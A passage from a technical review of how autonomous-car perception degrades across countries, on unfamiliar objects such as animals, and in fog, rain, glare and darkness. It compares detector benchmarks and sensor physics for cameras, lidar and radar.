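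Most of this drop comes from the size of the cars. The average car in KITTI is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high, so its box has a volume of 9.6 cubic metres. In Waymo's collection the average is 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79 metres, or 18.1 cubic metres. Suppose that the detector puts a box of average KITTI size exactly in the middle of an average car from Waymo's collection. The smaller box then lies completely inside the larger one, and the overlap is

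9.6 / 18.1 = 53%.

The box fails the test even though its position is perfect. Even seen from above, where only length and width count, the overlap is 6.3 / 10.1, or 62%. The actual scores are above zero because some American cars are small and the detector partly adapts its boxes to the laser points it receives.

A lidar detector cannot measure a whole car, because the laser pulses reflect only from the sides that face the sensor. It estimates the rest of the bounding box from the cars in its training data, so a detector trained on German hatchbacks fills in the box for an American pickup as if the truck were a hatchback.

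Two checks support this explanation. When the researchers tested on KITTI and lowered the required overlap to below 40%, detectors trained on the other collections did about as well as KITTI's own, which means they had found the cars but drawn the boxes badly. When the researchers gave each of the KITTI detector's boxes the car's true size, without changing its position or direction, the score on Waymo's cars rose from 11.9% to 77.1%.

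True sizes are not available on the road, but averages are. The researchers enlarged the cars in the KITTI recordings, both the laser points and the labelled boxes, by the difference between the two averages, and continued the detector's training on the altered data. This requires no labelled recordings from the new country. They also tried two alternatives: adding the difference directly to the boxes the detector produced, and fine-tuning it on ten labelled scenes from the new collection. These are the results for nearby cars in Waymo's collection:

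| Training | Score seen from above | Score in 3D |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI only | 45.2% | 11.9% |
| KITTI, with the finished boxes enlarged | 86.1% | 16.2% |
| KITTI, with the cars in the training data enlarged | 84.6% | 53.3% |
| KITTI, then ten labelled Waymo scenes | 87.4% | 70.9% |
| Waymo only | 90.1% | 85.3% |

Enlarging the cars in the training data recovered 41 of the 73 points that the detector had lost in 3D. Enlarging the boxes that the detector output barely improved the 3D score, because the detector had already made some of them larger and the correction made those too large. The average car sizes used for the correction can come from sales data instead of labelled recordings. In the four years before the study, the average new car sold was 5.15 metres long in the United States and 4.40 metres long in Germany, and a correction based on these figures worked almost as well.

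The correction helped less at longer distances. It raised the 3D score from 12.0% to 25.1% for cars 50 to 70 metres away, which is about the distance at which a car at highway speed has to start braking. The detector trained on Waymo's data scored 41.1% at that range.

Differences in car size and country do not explain the whole drop in accuracy. On Waymo's data, a detector trained on Lyft's data scored 64.7% and one trained on Argoverse scored 40.2%. These scores were 21 and 45 points lower than that of a detector trained on Waymo's own data, although all three datasets are American. Differences in lidars and labelling rules probably each account for part of the drop. Waymo's dataset labels every kind of vehicle as a car, so trucks and buses presumably raise its average car size. Part of the apparent size difference between Germany and the United States may therefore come from the labels,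 though the sales data show that the rest is real.

A German-trained car could still detect most American traffic despite the fall from 85.3% to 11.9%. When it follows another vehicle, its lidar measures the distance to the rear bumper directly, so a box that ends 0.9 metres short of the vehicle's front barely affects when to brake. The box's centre is off by about 0.46 metres, which would count as correct even at the strictest distance threshold in the nuScenes test. The error is more dangerous when the hidden end of a vehicle reaches into the car's path, for instance when a long pickup sticks out of a side street.

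### Auto-rickshaws, cattle and ordinary photographs

Correcting for size works only if the new country has the same kinds of vehicle in different sizes. Average dimensions from a sales register can't teach a detector to recognise an auto-rickshaw, which has three wheels and open sides. The India Driving Dataset, a public collection of labelled images from Indian roads, includes auto-rickshaws and animals among its classes, since traffic there often shares the road with cattle.

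Such traffic also complicates comparisons between places. If researchers test a detector trained in Europe on Indian roads and score only the classes that both datasets share, the result leaves out the rickshaws and cattle that make Indian roads different. If they include those classes, the detector scores zero on them because it wasn't trained to label them, even if it drew a box around each object and a car would have avoided it. Both scores are useful, but averaging them would hide which problem the detector has.

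Detectors can lose a lot of accuracy when the type of picture changes, even if the country does not. *Enhancing Vision-Based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Reda, El sheimy and Moussa, University of Calgary, 2026) tested camera-based detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, on the German street images in KITTI. The scores are mean average precision, and the last column gives the result after fine-tuning with 100 passes through the KITTI training images.

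| Detector | On COCO | On KITTI, without fine-tuning | On KITTI, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 53.0% | 34.3% | 79.1% |
| YOLO11-L | 55.0% | 51.3% | 76.2% |

YOLO11-L's score after fine-tuning shows that KITTI is an easier test than COCO, with fewer classes and a camera that always faces forward. A small version of YOLO11 even scored higher on KITTI before any fine-tuning than on COCO (44.0% against 40.9%), which would make no sense if the tests were equally hard. The first two columns therefore understate the effect of the move. YOLO11-L's scores there differ little, but it scored 25 points lower on KITTI before fine-tuning than after, and RT-DETR-L scored 45 points lower.

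As with the two kangaroo networks, detectors with similar scores in the setting they were trained in had very different scores in the new one. Fine-tuning reversed their order, with ten passes through the KITTI images enough to bring RT-DETR-L to 61.7% and YOLO11-L to 64.9%. The detector that transfers best without local data is therefore not necessarily the best choice for a company that can collect some.

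### Claims that driving models adapt to new countries

Some companies now argue that large driving models have made this problem much smaller. Their end-to-end systems use one neural network to turn sensor data into a driving path or into steering and braking. The network learns mainly from recordings of human driving instead of from labelled boxes around objects. Wayve, a British developer, is among those claiming that such a model can adapt to a new country with little local data.

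The claim is plausible. A network that never outputs a car's exact length cannot be penalised for getting it wrong, and training on recordings from many places makes it less likely to rely on any one background. Independent measurements on detectors also support the claim. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, ten labelled scenes brought the KITTI detector most of the way to the level of local training. Fergus needed only about 150 images per class, and in his study the choice of base model affected results on the main test more than a tenfold increase in local data did.

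However, these measurements concern common objects. Ten street scenes contain many cars but probably no cattle, so training on them can improve a detector's recognition of cars but not of cows. The British test had too few red squirrels and muntjac to measure whether detection of them improved. Similarly, a few hundred hours of driving in Australia would teach a model a lot about lanes, signs and other drivers, but most of the kangaroos recorded would be sitting by the roadside and very few would hop in front of the car.

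The detector studies also measured something different from what companies report. Researchers can publish the test images, retrain the detector on local data and let others repeat the comparison. A company that announces success in a new country normally relies on its own drives, on routes it chose, with its own definition of an error. Outsiders cannot train a commercial model from scratch on local data, so they don't know how well it could perform there. Human supervision during the drives can also hide failures.

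An outside evaluator could still test Wayve's claim without access to the model's training. The company would freeze one version of the software before training it on any local data and another after training it on a stated number of hours of local data. The evaluator would drive both versions on the same routes, record every intervention by the supervising driver, and stage encounters with dummy animals, because ordinary drives include too few real animals. Until someone publishes such results, the claim is plausible for everyday traffic but unproven for rare hazards.

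## Benchmarks of objects that are not on the detector's list

Because ordinary drives include so few animals, researchers collect pictures of unusual objects on purpose and test detectors on those.

### What a detector does with an unknown animal

A detector with no animals on its class list may treat a kangaroo as background, label it as a listed class, or draw a low-confidence box around it.

Detectors miss objects that are not on their list partly because of how they are trained. Training penalises the detector for drawing a box around anything the labellers left unmarked. If kangaroos appear in the recordings without labels, the detector learns to ignore them. The planning software then receives nothing about them from the detector, and the car brakes only if another part of the system reports an obstacle.

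If the detector classifies a kangaroo as a pedestrian, the car may well brake, but it will predict the wrong movement. A kangaroo six metres from the lane and hopping towards it at six metres a second would reach it in one second, while a pedestrian at a normal walking pace would need more than four.

Systems usually discard boxes with confidence below a set threshold, so even if the detector finds an animal, the car may start to brake only when the animal is close enough for the confidence to rise above that threshold.

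Low confidence is also less common than one might expect. Many networks convert each class's raw score s into a percentage with the softmax formula, which divides e^s by the sum of e^s over all classes. Suppose a kangaroo gets raw scores of 4 for "pedestrian", 2 for "cyclist" and 0 for "car". Softmax converts these to about 87%, 12% and 2%. The formula has no option for "none of these", so the 87% means only that the animal looks more like a pedestrian than like a cyclist or a car. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) note in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that networks tend to be overconfident even about objects they have never seen.

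### How few animals the driving collections contain

The nuScenes detection test has no animal class, and *DrivIng* dropped its own for lack of examples. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) measured the shortage of unusual objects more broadly. It searched three collections, totalling more than a million scenes, for objects that blocked or were about to block the car's path and were either missing from the usual class lists or untypical of their class. The search yielded 1,500 scenes and 5,937 objects.

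Most of CODA's scenes came from ONCE, a Chinese collection of a million scenes, of which 1,057 (about 0.1%) qualified. Another 309 came from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes. CODA is devoted to unusual hazards, but most of its objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment. Animals are one of its seven broad groups.

The search method probably missed some animals. For ONCE, software grouped nearby lidar points into objects and projected each group onto the camera image. It then deleted groups that a second program classified as background, such as vegetation, and groups that an ordinary detector recognised as a common class. People checked the roughly 10% of scenes that remained. The deletion step would have removed an animal that the detector confidently classified as a pedestrian, or a deer that the second program classified as a bush. The benchmark therefore underrepresents both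 of these dangerous errors.

Ordinary detectors still did badly on what was left. The best reached a recall of 12.8%, averaged over stricter and looser requirements for how closely the predicted box had to match the object's position. A detector designed to mark unfamiliar objects as "unknown" did somewhat better in some respects, but no method was clearly best. All the methods date from 2022 or earlier, so these results don't show how often a car on sale in 2026 would miss such objects.

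### Scoring unknown objects pixel by pixel

In most work on out-of-distribution objects, the software gives every pixel of an image an anomaly score, rather than drawing boxes as in CODA's test. The benchmark then checks whether the unknown object's pixels score higher than the rest.

Chan and colleagues built two such benchmarks. The anomaly track has 100 images from around the world. They show 26 types of object, including animals and strange vehicles, that fit none of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, a collection of images of mostly German city streets. The track grew out of RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 images, half of which show animals, according to *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025). The obstacle track has 327 images from Germany and Switzerland with objects such as stuffed toys and tree stumps on the road, and it scores detections only on the road surface. The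 organisers keep the correct answers private, so developers must submit their results to a server.

The benchmark reports average precision over pixels and the false-positive rate at 95% detection. The second measure is the share of ordinary pixels the software wrongly marks when its threshold is just low enough to mark 95% of the pixels that belong to unknown objects.

The simplest anomaly score is one minus the highest softmax probability. Its average precision on the anomaly track was only 28%, because of the overconfidence described above. Another approach redraws the scene from the known classes and looks for places where the copy differs from the original. Maximised entropy, the best method of 2021, uses pictures of objects outside the known classes to train the network to spread its confidence evenly over those classes when such an object appears. More recent methods start from large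 networks already trained on very many images. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) models which image features are typical of each known class and treats untypical features as anomalies. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) moves bins and other roadside objects onto the road in its training images, so that the network learns to detect objects in the wrong place as well as those with an unusual texture.

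The table gives the scores that these papers report, together with those of UNO, a method from 2024.

| Method | Anomaly track: average precision | Anomaly track: false positives | Obstacle track: average precision | Obstacle track: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy (2021) | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |
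| SAFe (2026) | 95.9% | 4.1% | 95.5% | 0.04% |

Large objects dominate pixel-level scores, which make the problem look almost solved. The objects in the anomaly track cover 4% of the image on average, and some cover 40%. A cow that fills a fifth of the image counts as much as 200 cows that each fill a thousandth of it, but a car at highway speed needs to detect the small, distant ones.

Results are worse when objects are counted instead of pixels. Maximised entropy, which scored 85.5% on pixels, missed 85 of the 262 anomalous regions in the 100 images and marked 413 regions that were not anomalies, even by Chan and colleagues' loosest standard for a match. *OoDIS* (2024) also requires the software to separate individual objects. Delić and colleagues scored 17.7% on the anomaly images in this test, the best result in their comparison. Missing a region altogether can be dangerous, but part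 of this drop is harmless for driving, because the car brakes just the same if the software marks three cows as one large obstacle.

Fishyscapes, an older benchmark, also has two parts. The first pastes foreign objects into Cityscapes images, and the second uses photographs of small items on German roads. LARAD scored 98.0% on the pasted objects and 77.8% on the real ones. Mu and colleagues attribute the lower score to LARAD's reliance on scene layout, which helps little with very small, isolated objects. In the real photographs, LARAD and SAFe each wrongly marked about 11% of the ordinary pixels when set to detect 95% of the object pixels.

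A lead of a few points on Fishyscapes means little, because reported scores for the same method can differ by more than 50 points. For the real photographs, Mu and colleagues report 93.6% for PixOOD, a rival method, while Delić and colleagues report 40.6% for it on their validation images. The papers may have used different images or different versions of the method.

The scores also depend on where the images come from. Delić and colleagues tested several methods trained on Cityscapes on another benchmark, ISSU. On its still images of general anomalies, UNO had an average precision of 55.5%. At the threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous pixels, it also marked 92.9% of the ordinary ones, compared with 2.0% on the anomaly track. New surroundings can thus make nearly the whole scene look anomalous, similar to the drop in performance that ordinary detectors show when they are used in a different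 region. At the same detection rate, SAFe marked only 16.9% of the ordinary pixels in the ISSU images, but its average precision was 32.1%.

It is also slow. SAFe took 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics processor, enough time for a car at 100 km/h to travel 214 metres. LARAD uses a single network to avoid such delays.

### Five known species and six unknown ones

In *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues tested only animals. They trained classifiers on Africa's "Big Five" (buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino) and tested whether these would recognise six other species as unknown: impala, zebra, cheetah, giraffe, wildebeest and hippo. They chose most of the six species for their possible resemblance to one of the Big Five. For example, a cheetah's pattern may look like a leopard's in a poor image.

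One of their methods identifies the species in each image twice, once with a small network and once by finding the species whose average features are closest to the image's. If the two answers agree, the method accepts that species, and otherwise it reports an unknown animal.

This method correctly flagged 88.7% of the unknown animals when it used a general-purpose image network as its base. It also rejected many known animals, because the two answers sometimes disagreed about those too. Accuracy fell from 90.4% to 69.9% on elephants and from 95.1% to 83.1% on buffalo, but by only three points on leopards. The general-purpose network also did better overall than networks trained specifically on wildlife.

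This mistake would matter little for a car, which should brake for an elephant whether or not it identifies the species. The images were also camera-trap pictures that another program had already cropped to the animals. The study therefore does not test a car's harder task of telling an unknown animal from a shadow, a rock or a bush, where the same trade-off has worse consequences.

### One false alarm in a hundred frames

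Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of the frames in which the road is clear. On a clear road, it would average one false alarm every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. If the car braked for each one, it would be unusable, and drivers behind could run into it. To get down to one false alarm an hour, the detector would have to be wrong in only one of 36,000 frames, or about 0.003%.

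A developer can raise the confidence threshold to remove false boxes, but that also removes boxes around real animals. In the earlier example with five deer and six boxes, a threshold of 30% keeps all six boxes, which mark four deer, a bush and a post. Raising the threshold to 80% removes the bush and the post, but also two of the four deer.

Requiring several detections in a row helps more, but errors in successive frames are not independent. A shadow that looks like an animal in one frame usually still looks like one a tenth of a second later. If the errors were independent, three false alarms in a row would have a probability of one in a million, or about one such event in 28 hours of driving. The rule also delays detection and misses animals. Waiting for the third frame adds 0.2 seconds, or almost six metres at 100 km/h, and a detector that finds a distant deer in 70% of frames finds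 it in three given frames in a row only 34% of the time.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how often animals appear. If a car meets an animal in its path once in 100 hours and has one false alarm an hour, 99% of its animal alarms are false. On a forest road with an encounter every hour and the same false alarm rate, half of the alarms are real. A detection threshold that suits one region may therefore produce too high a share of false alarms in another.

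A car can make this trade-off less severe by easing off the accelerator on weak evidence and braking hard only when the evidence is strong. Slowing from 100 to 80 km/h shortens the braking distance by more than a third, since the distance grows with the square of the speed. But even gentle slowing becomes a nuisance if it happens six times a minute.

The pixel benchmarks do not directly measure how often such alarms occur. On the obstacle track, SAFe wrongly flags 0.04% of road pixels, or about 320 pixels per image if the road fills 40% of a two-megapixel image. The smallest real obstacles in that test cover around 50 pixels. Software can filter out the stray pixels if they are scattered, but if they form a patch, the car detects an obstacle that is not there.

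### Avoiding an object without naming it

Developers rightly point out that a car does not have to identify an object from a class list to avoid hitting it. If something half a metre high stands in the lane, the car should stop or steer around it.

Software can find possible obstacles in lidar data without a list of objects. In *CODA*, and in a method by Waymo researchers, the software first finds the road surface. It repeatedly picks a few lidar points at random, fits a plane through them and counts how many other points lie close to it, then keeps the plane with the highest count. It removes the points on that plane and groups the remaining ones by how close they are to each other. Each group, whether it comes from a car or a kangaroo, is a possible obstacle. In *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this approach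 as treating object discovery as a problem of geometry instead of meaning.

The method has trouble with animals that are low or far away. If a lidar's beams are 0.4 degrees apart vertically, neighbouring beams are 42 centimetres apart at 60 metres, so an animal 30 centimetres tall reflects at most one row of points. At 30 metres it reflects one or two rows, and removing the road surface may then delete the lower one. Li and colleagues removed ground-level points partly to exclude tin cans and small branches, and they discarded groups of points that were very small or very far from the sensor. These steps can also remove a hedgehog or a deer lying on the road.

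Grouping by closeness is also a crude way to separate objects. A deer standing against a bush may end up in the same group as the bush. Tall grass or a drifting plastic bag can form its own group and cause needless braking. Other sensors or a classifier still have to identify the object to decide whether the car can safely drive on.

Occupancy estimation applies the same idea to a whole scene. The software divides the space around the car into small cubes and estimates whether each is occupied and, in some designs, how its contents are moving. Because it does not need to fit a box around each object, it can represent a fallen tree or a trailer with a long overhanging load. It can also work with camera images, but then it has to infer distances, which introduces errors. Small animals remain difficult. If the cubes are 40 centimetres wide, a hare and the road beneath it may share one, and the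 software has to classify the whole cube as either occupied or free.

Neither approach predicts what an animal will do. Both treat a kangaroo and a bush at the roadside as obstacles outside the lane. A human driver who recognises the kangaroo slows down before it moves, but a car that detects only an occupied space has no basis for doing so. Once the animal starts to hop, the software needs at least two measurements to compute its speed, and by then the car may have covered much of the distance it needed for braking. Uber's test car in Tempe had this problem with objects it classed as "other".

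To detect an unlisted animal, a car only has to recognize it as an animal, which is easier than identifying its species. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), a camera-trap study of African wildlife, a general animal detector missed the animal in 1.6% of images from new datasets, while the classifier got the species wrong in about 10%. A car would miss more because it has to detect animals from further away, but the result suggests that a single "animal" class, trained on many species, could cover many of the animals missing from a list of individual species.

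### Detectors that accept any word

An open-vocabulary detector replaces the fixed class list with words that a developer supplies in ordinary language. It uses a vision-language model, which is trained on captioned pictures to turn images and text into lists of numbers, so that a photograph of a kangaroo and the word "kangaroo" get similar lists. The detector computes a list for each object and compares it with the lists for the developer's words. To add a new animal, the developer types its name instead of labelling thousands of images.

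The method by Huang and colleagues transfers this ability to lidar. During training, the researchers located each group of lidar points described above in the camera images and used a vision-language model to compute the list of numbers for that group. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, also described each object's type, appearance, surroundings and actions. The lidar detector learned to reproduce both kinds of information, so it doesn't need camera images after training. The researchers report the best results so far for this kind of detection on Waymo's public dataset and nuScenes.

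Two parts of the design limit what it proves about animals. The detector still learned to draw its boxes from a separate set of labelled boxes, so it may be less reliable at locating an object with an unfamiliar shape than at naming it. The nuScenes detection test also contains no animals. In *Towards Open-Vocabulary Multimodal 3D Object Detection with Attributes* (2025), for instance, the researchers withheld some or all of the ten standard nuScenes classes during training and used those as the "new" classes. Recognising a bus without having trained on labelled buses is a real achievement, but buses have a regular shape and pictures of them are common on the internet. According to the same study, one competing method needs the typical size of each new class in advance, so it still requires some of the work that the open vocabulary was meant to save.

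Vision-language models have also improved some anomaly scores. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), such a model reached an average precision of 69.5% on the real photographs in Fishyscapes, compared with 46.0% for an earlier method, but still scored below LARAD and SAFe. On the public sample images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports scores 1.3 points worse than an older method's on the anomaly images and 4.7 points better on the obstacle images. The samples contain only ten anomaly images and 30 obstacle images, so neither difference is strong evidence.

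Open-vocabulary detectors also involve a trade-off between missed objects and false alarms. Someone still has to choose the words and decide how similar an object must be to "animal" before the car brakes. If the threshold is low, the car may brake for a brown bin bag.

### Whether an animal is a corner case

Engineers often call animals "corner cases", meaning rare and difficult situations. Li and colleagues give a dog crossing the street as an example of what detectors miss. But they define novelty by the class lists of existing datasets, and *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) likewise defines corner cases by the distribution of the training data. Under such definitions, a deer is a corner case for software trained in cities but not for software trained on forest roads, regardless of how common deer are where the car drives.

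The collections behind CODA contain few unusual objects, largely because, as Li and colleagues write, most of their scenes come from well-regulated urban areas. Anyone who takes this to mean that such objects are rare on all roads will underestimate the hazard. Sweden had 47,000 accidents with wild animals in 2010, almost 130 a day. Animals are a hazard in cities too, where robotaxis have hit pets.

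Counting frames also makes frequent encounters look rare. If a driver on a country road meets one deer an hour and sees it for three seconds, the deer appears in 0.08% of the frames, which is close to the share of ONCE scenes that qualified for CODA. The number of separate encounters per 1,000 kilometres, by type of road, would describe the danger much better than the number of labelled animals.

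The term "corner case" is useful for collecting data. Most frames show no animal, even on rural roads, so a developer who samples recordings at random will find very few animals, and searching for corner cases is an efficient way to find more. The term becomes a problem when developers also use it to decide how much testing a hazard deserves. A company that wants to operate in rural Sweden or Australia has reason to treat large animals as it treats pedestrians, with their own class, their own movement models and a published detection rate at the distances where braking must begin.

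## How fog, rain, snow and glare affect each sensor

Even a detector that recognizes animals well needs a usable signal from them. Fog, rain, snow and dust weaken light and radio signals along their path (attenuation) and scatter some of the signal back to the sensor (backscatter). Both effects depend largely on the size of the particles relative to the signal's wavelength, so weather that disables one sensor may hardly affect another.

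### Contrast in camera images

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path from a deer to the camera. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so a share of exp(−aR) is left after a distance R, where a is the attenuation coefficient and is larger in denser fog. By day the droplets also scatter daylight into the camera. This adds the same amount of light to the deer and to the trees just behind it, while the difference in brightness between them shrinks to exp(−aR) of its original size. The deer's contrast, measured against the brightness of the fog, therefore falls as exp(−aR).

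Meteorologists define visibility by the same law. The standard measure is the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, 2026). Because exp(−3) is about 5%, *a* is roughly 3 divided by the visibility. At a visibility of 50 metres, *a* is 0.06 per metre, and a deer 40 metres away keeps exp(−2.4), or 9%, of its contrast.

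If the deer's brightness differs from that of the trees by 30% in clear air, the difference in the fog is less than 3%. In an image with 256 brightness levels and the fog at about level 150, only four levels separate the deer from its background, and image noise can easily hide them.

At night there is no daylight to form the veil, but the headlights have to illuminate the deer. Their light passes through the fog on the way to the deer and back, so the deer's brightness falls as exp(−2aR). The headlights also light up the fog just in front of the car, which is why high beams reduce visibility in thick fog.

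### Attenuation in lidar

A lidar pulse makes the same round trip by day and by night. If the object is large enough to catch the whole beam, the returned signal is proportional to

reflectivity × exp(−2aR) / R².

Even in clear air, a lidar return weakens with the square of the distance R to the object, because the reflected light spreads out on its way back. Fog weakens it further by a factor of exp(−2aR), where a is the fog's attenuation coefficient. At 40 metres in fog with 50-metre visibility, this factor is exp(−4.8), so the return has about 0.8% of its clear-air strength.

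That is far less than the camera's 9%, but the lidar doesn't necessarily lose the object first. The camera has to separate the object from a bright background, while the lidar has to separate a short pulse from noise, and at close range it has a lot of signal to spare. Smith and colleagues tested a lidar with a rated range of 220 metres for a target that reflects 10% of the light. In clear air, the same target at 40 metres returns (220/40)², or about 30 times, the signal needed for detection. The lidar can therefore detect it with 3.3% of the clear-air signal, but not with 0.8%. A target that reflects 80% of the light returns eight times as much signal, so the lidar needs only 0.4% of the clear-air signal to detect it, and 0.8% is enough.

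An object's colour can make it easier to detect with either the camera or the lidar. A white van has little contrast against white fog in a camera image but returns a strong lidar pulse, while a dark animal may stand out in the image but return almost nothing to the lidar.

The table applies both formulas to this lidar and a target that reflects 10%. It leaves out backscatter, so the lidar ranges are optimistic.

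| Visibility | Contrast left at 40 m | Lidar signal left at 40 m | Lidar range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 100% | 220 m |
| 1,000 m | 89% | 79% | 143 m |
| 200 m | 55% | 30% | 73 m |
| 100 m | 30% | 9% | 50 m |
| 50 m | 9% | 0.8% | 32 m |

At a visibility of 100 metres, this lidar would detect a dark animal barely in time for a car to brake from 100 km/h, which takes about 48 metres. A stronger laser would help little in fog. Doubling the laser's power would extend the range from 220 to 311 metres in clear air, but only from 32 to 36 metres in the densest fog in the table. Eye-safety rules also limit its power.

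### Backscatter and false points

Droplets close to the car return the strongest backscatter because their light travels the shortest distance. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset of driving in fog, uses a simple rule: if the fog's return is stronger than the object's, the lidar records a false point nearer to the car; otherwise, it records the object with a weaker return. An animal can therefore be missing from the data even though its reflection reaches the sensor.

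In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built a lidar that records the whole returning signal in steps of a billionth of a second, whereas most lidars report only the two or three strongest peaks for each pulse. They parked one to three cars 10 to 20 metres away and released fog from a machine between the lidar and the cars. In the densest of three fog categories, where reflections from the cars had less than 40% of their clear-air strength, the car's surface produced the strongest peak for only 11.6% of the pulses sent towards the cars, and one of the three strongest for 34.9%. In the lightest category, it produced one of the three strongest for 87.1%.

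The signal loss in the densest fog category was modest compared with the losses in the table. In uniform fog with a visibility of about 100 metres, a reflection from 15 metres away falls to 40% of its clear-air strength, and the formula without backscatter predicts that a lidar would easily detect a car at that distance. Backscatter is therefore a large part of the problem, at least when the fog is concentrated in front of the object. The full signal still contains some of the reflections that ordinary lidars discard, but Ikeda and colleagues have not yet published results for software that recovers them. Their sensor is experimental, and commercial ones may behave differently.

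Commercial lidars differ widely in how many false points they produce. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* reports outdoor measurements in which one lidar began to record points in empty air when visibility fell below 2,500 metres, and another below 800 metres. A third recorded almost none at any visibility. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about the lidar on another car. A filter strict enough to remove false points may also remove the few points that a distant animal returns.

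### Radar in fog and rain

Car radar usually works at 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets measure 0.001 to 0.04 millimetres, according to *FogDrive*, and particles so much smaller than the wavelength scatter very little of the radar signal, though they do absorb some of it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, gives a formula for this loss in *Attenuation due to clouds and fog* (2023), based on the frequency, the temperature and the amount of water in the air. Fog contains about 0.5 grams of water per cubic metre when visibility is 50 metres.

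At 77 GHz and 10 °C, the formula gives a loss of 1.6 decibels per kilometre. Decibels are logarithmic, so a loss of 3 leaves about half the signal and a loss of 10 leaves a tenth. For an object 40 metres away, the signal travels 80 metres and loses 0.13 decibels, so the radar echo keeps about 97% of its clear-air strength, compared with 0.8% for the lidar return.

Raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, close enough to the wavelength to scatter and absorb radar noticeably. For rain, ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005) gives

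loss per kilometre = k × (rain rate)^α.

At 77 GHz, with horizontally polarised waves, k is 1.132 and α is 0.7177. Rain of 50 millimetres an hour, a violent downpour, causes a loss of 1.132 × 50^0.7177, or 18.8 decibels per kilometre. The last column of the next table shows how far away a radar could detect an object in rain if it can detect the same object at up to 200 metres in dry air. Radar waves spread out on the way to a small object and again on the way back, so the echo falls with the fourth power of distance even without rain.

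| Rain per hour | Loss per kilometre | Echo left from 100 m | Radar range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 dB | 100% | 200 m |
| 10 mm | 5.9 dB | 76% | 177 m |
| 50 mm | 18.8 dB | 42% | 146 m |
| 100 mm | 30.8 dB | 24% | 127 m |

Real rain can cause a larger loss. Smith and colleagues, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the Met Office, the national weather service, ran radars, lidars and cameras in a field at Cardington for two years. In a cloudburst of more than 100 millimetres an hour, the echo from a reflector 175 metres away dropped by 20 decibels, to 1% of its normal strength. The ITU formula predicts a loss of about 12 decibels at the peak rate of 112 millimetres an hour. The researchers suspect that hail and water on the equipment, which the formula doesn't include, caused the extra loss.

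Raindrop size affects light less than it affects radar, but rain still weakens light much less than fog does. Rain of 50 millimetres an hour contains roughly 2 grams of water per cubic metre, four times as much as the thick fog, but the same amount of water blocks less light when it forms fewer, larger drops. With drops 2 millimetres across, the attenuation coefficient is about 0.003 per metre and visibility is about one kilometre, so a camera keeps 89% of the contrast at 40 metres. Water on the camera's window is often a bigger problem than rain in the air.

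### Radar's limits with animals

A radar that works in fog may still fail to distinguish an animal from nearby objects. The narrowest angle it can resolve, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres and a 10-centimetre antenna, this is 0.039 radians (2.2 degrees), or 2.3 metres at a distance of 60 metres. A deer standing two metres from a signpost can therefore merge with it into a single echo. The lidar that Ikeda and colleagues built has a horizontal resolution of 0.1 degrees, or about 10 centimetres at that distance. Radars with more antennas have finer resolution, and some also measure height.

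Guardrails, signs and parked cars produce many unwanted radar echoes, called clutter. To avoid braking for all of them, the software may give little weight to stationary echoes, including those from a deer standing in the road.

An animal's weaker echo also shortens the radar's range. Suppose a deer returns a hundredth of the signal a car does at the same distance. Because of the fourth-power law, the radar's range for the deer is shorter by a factor of 100^(1/4), or 3.2. A radar that detects the car at 200 metres would therefore detect the deer at 63 metres. Rain of 50 millimetres an hour would reduce that only to about 56 metres, so in this example the weak echo limits the radar more than the rain does.

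According to the review *Pedestrian Detection Techniques for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, radar maintains its detection range in fog and heavy rain, and its main drawback is low spatial resolution. Low resolution is also a drawback when detecting animals. The claim about heavy rain needs qualifying, because the Cardington cloudburst nearly hid from radar a metal reflector designed to return a strong echo.

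### Glare and darkness

When the sun is close to a camera's line of sight, it can saturate the pixels, so they record only white. Light that scatters inside the lens also reduces contrast elsewhere in the image, much as fog does. A shorter exposure keeps bright areas from saturating but darkens the rest. If a camera records 4,096 brightness levels and sets its exposure for a patch of road 10,000 times as bright as an animal in the shade, the animal's brightness is less than one level. Car cameras often combine a short and a long exposure to cover a wider range of brightness, but this can make a moving animal appear blurred or doubled.

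Fog and low sun can occur together. As the fog cleared after sunrise at Cardington, the camera began to overexpose the white parts of its target, and the measured sharpness became unstable.

Sunlight adds noise to lidar measurements because it contains the same infrared wavelengths as the laser. Filters that pass only a narrow band of wavelengths remove most of the sunlight, so the effect is strongest when the lidar points near the sun. Sunlight has practically no effect on radar.

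Darkness mainly affects cameras. A camera pixel that collects N particles of light has a random error of about √N. The error is 1% with 10,000 particles and 10% with 100, which is enough to hide an animal that is only slightly darker than the trees behind it. Averaging neighbouring pixels or using a longer exposure reduces this error but also blurs detail.

### When a warm animal stands out

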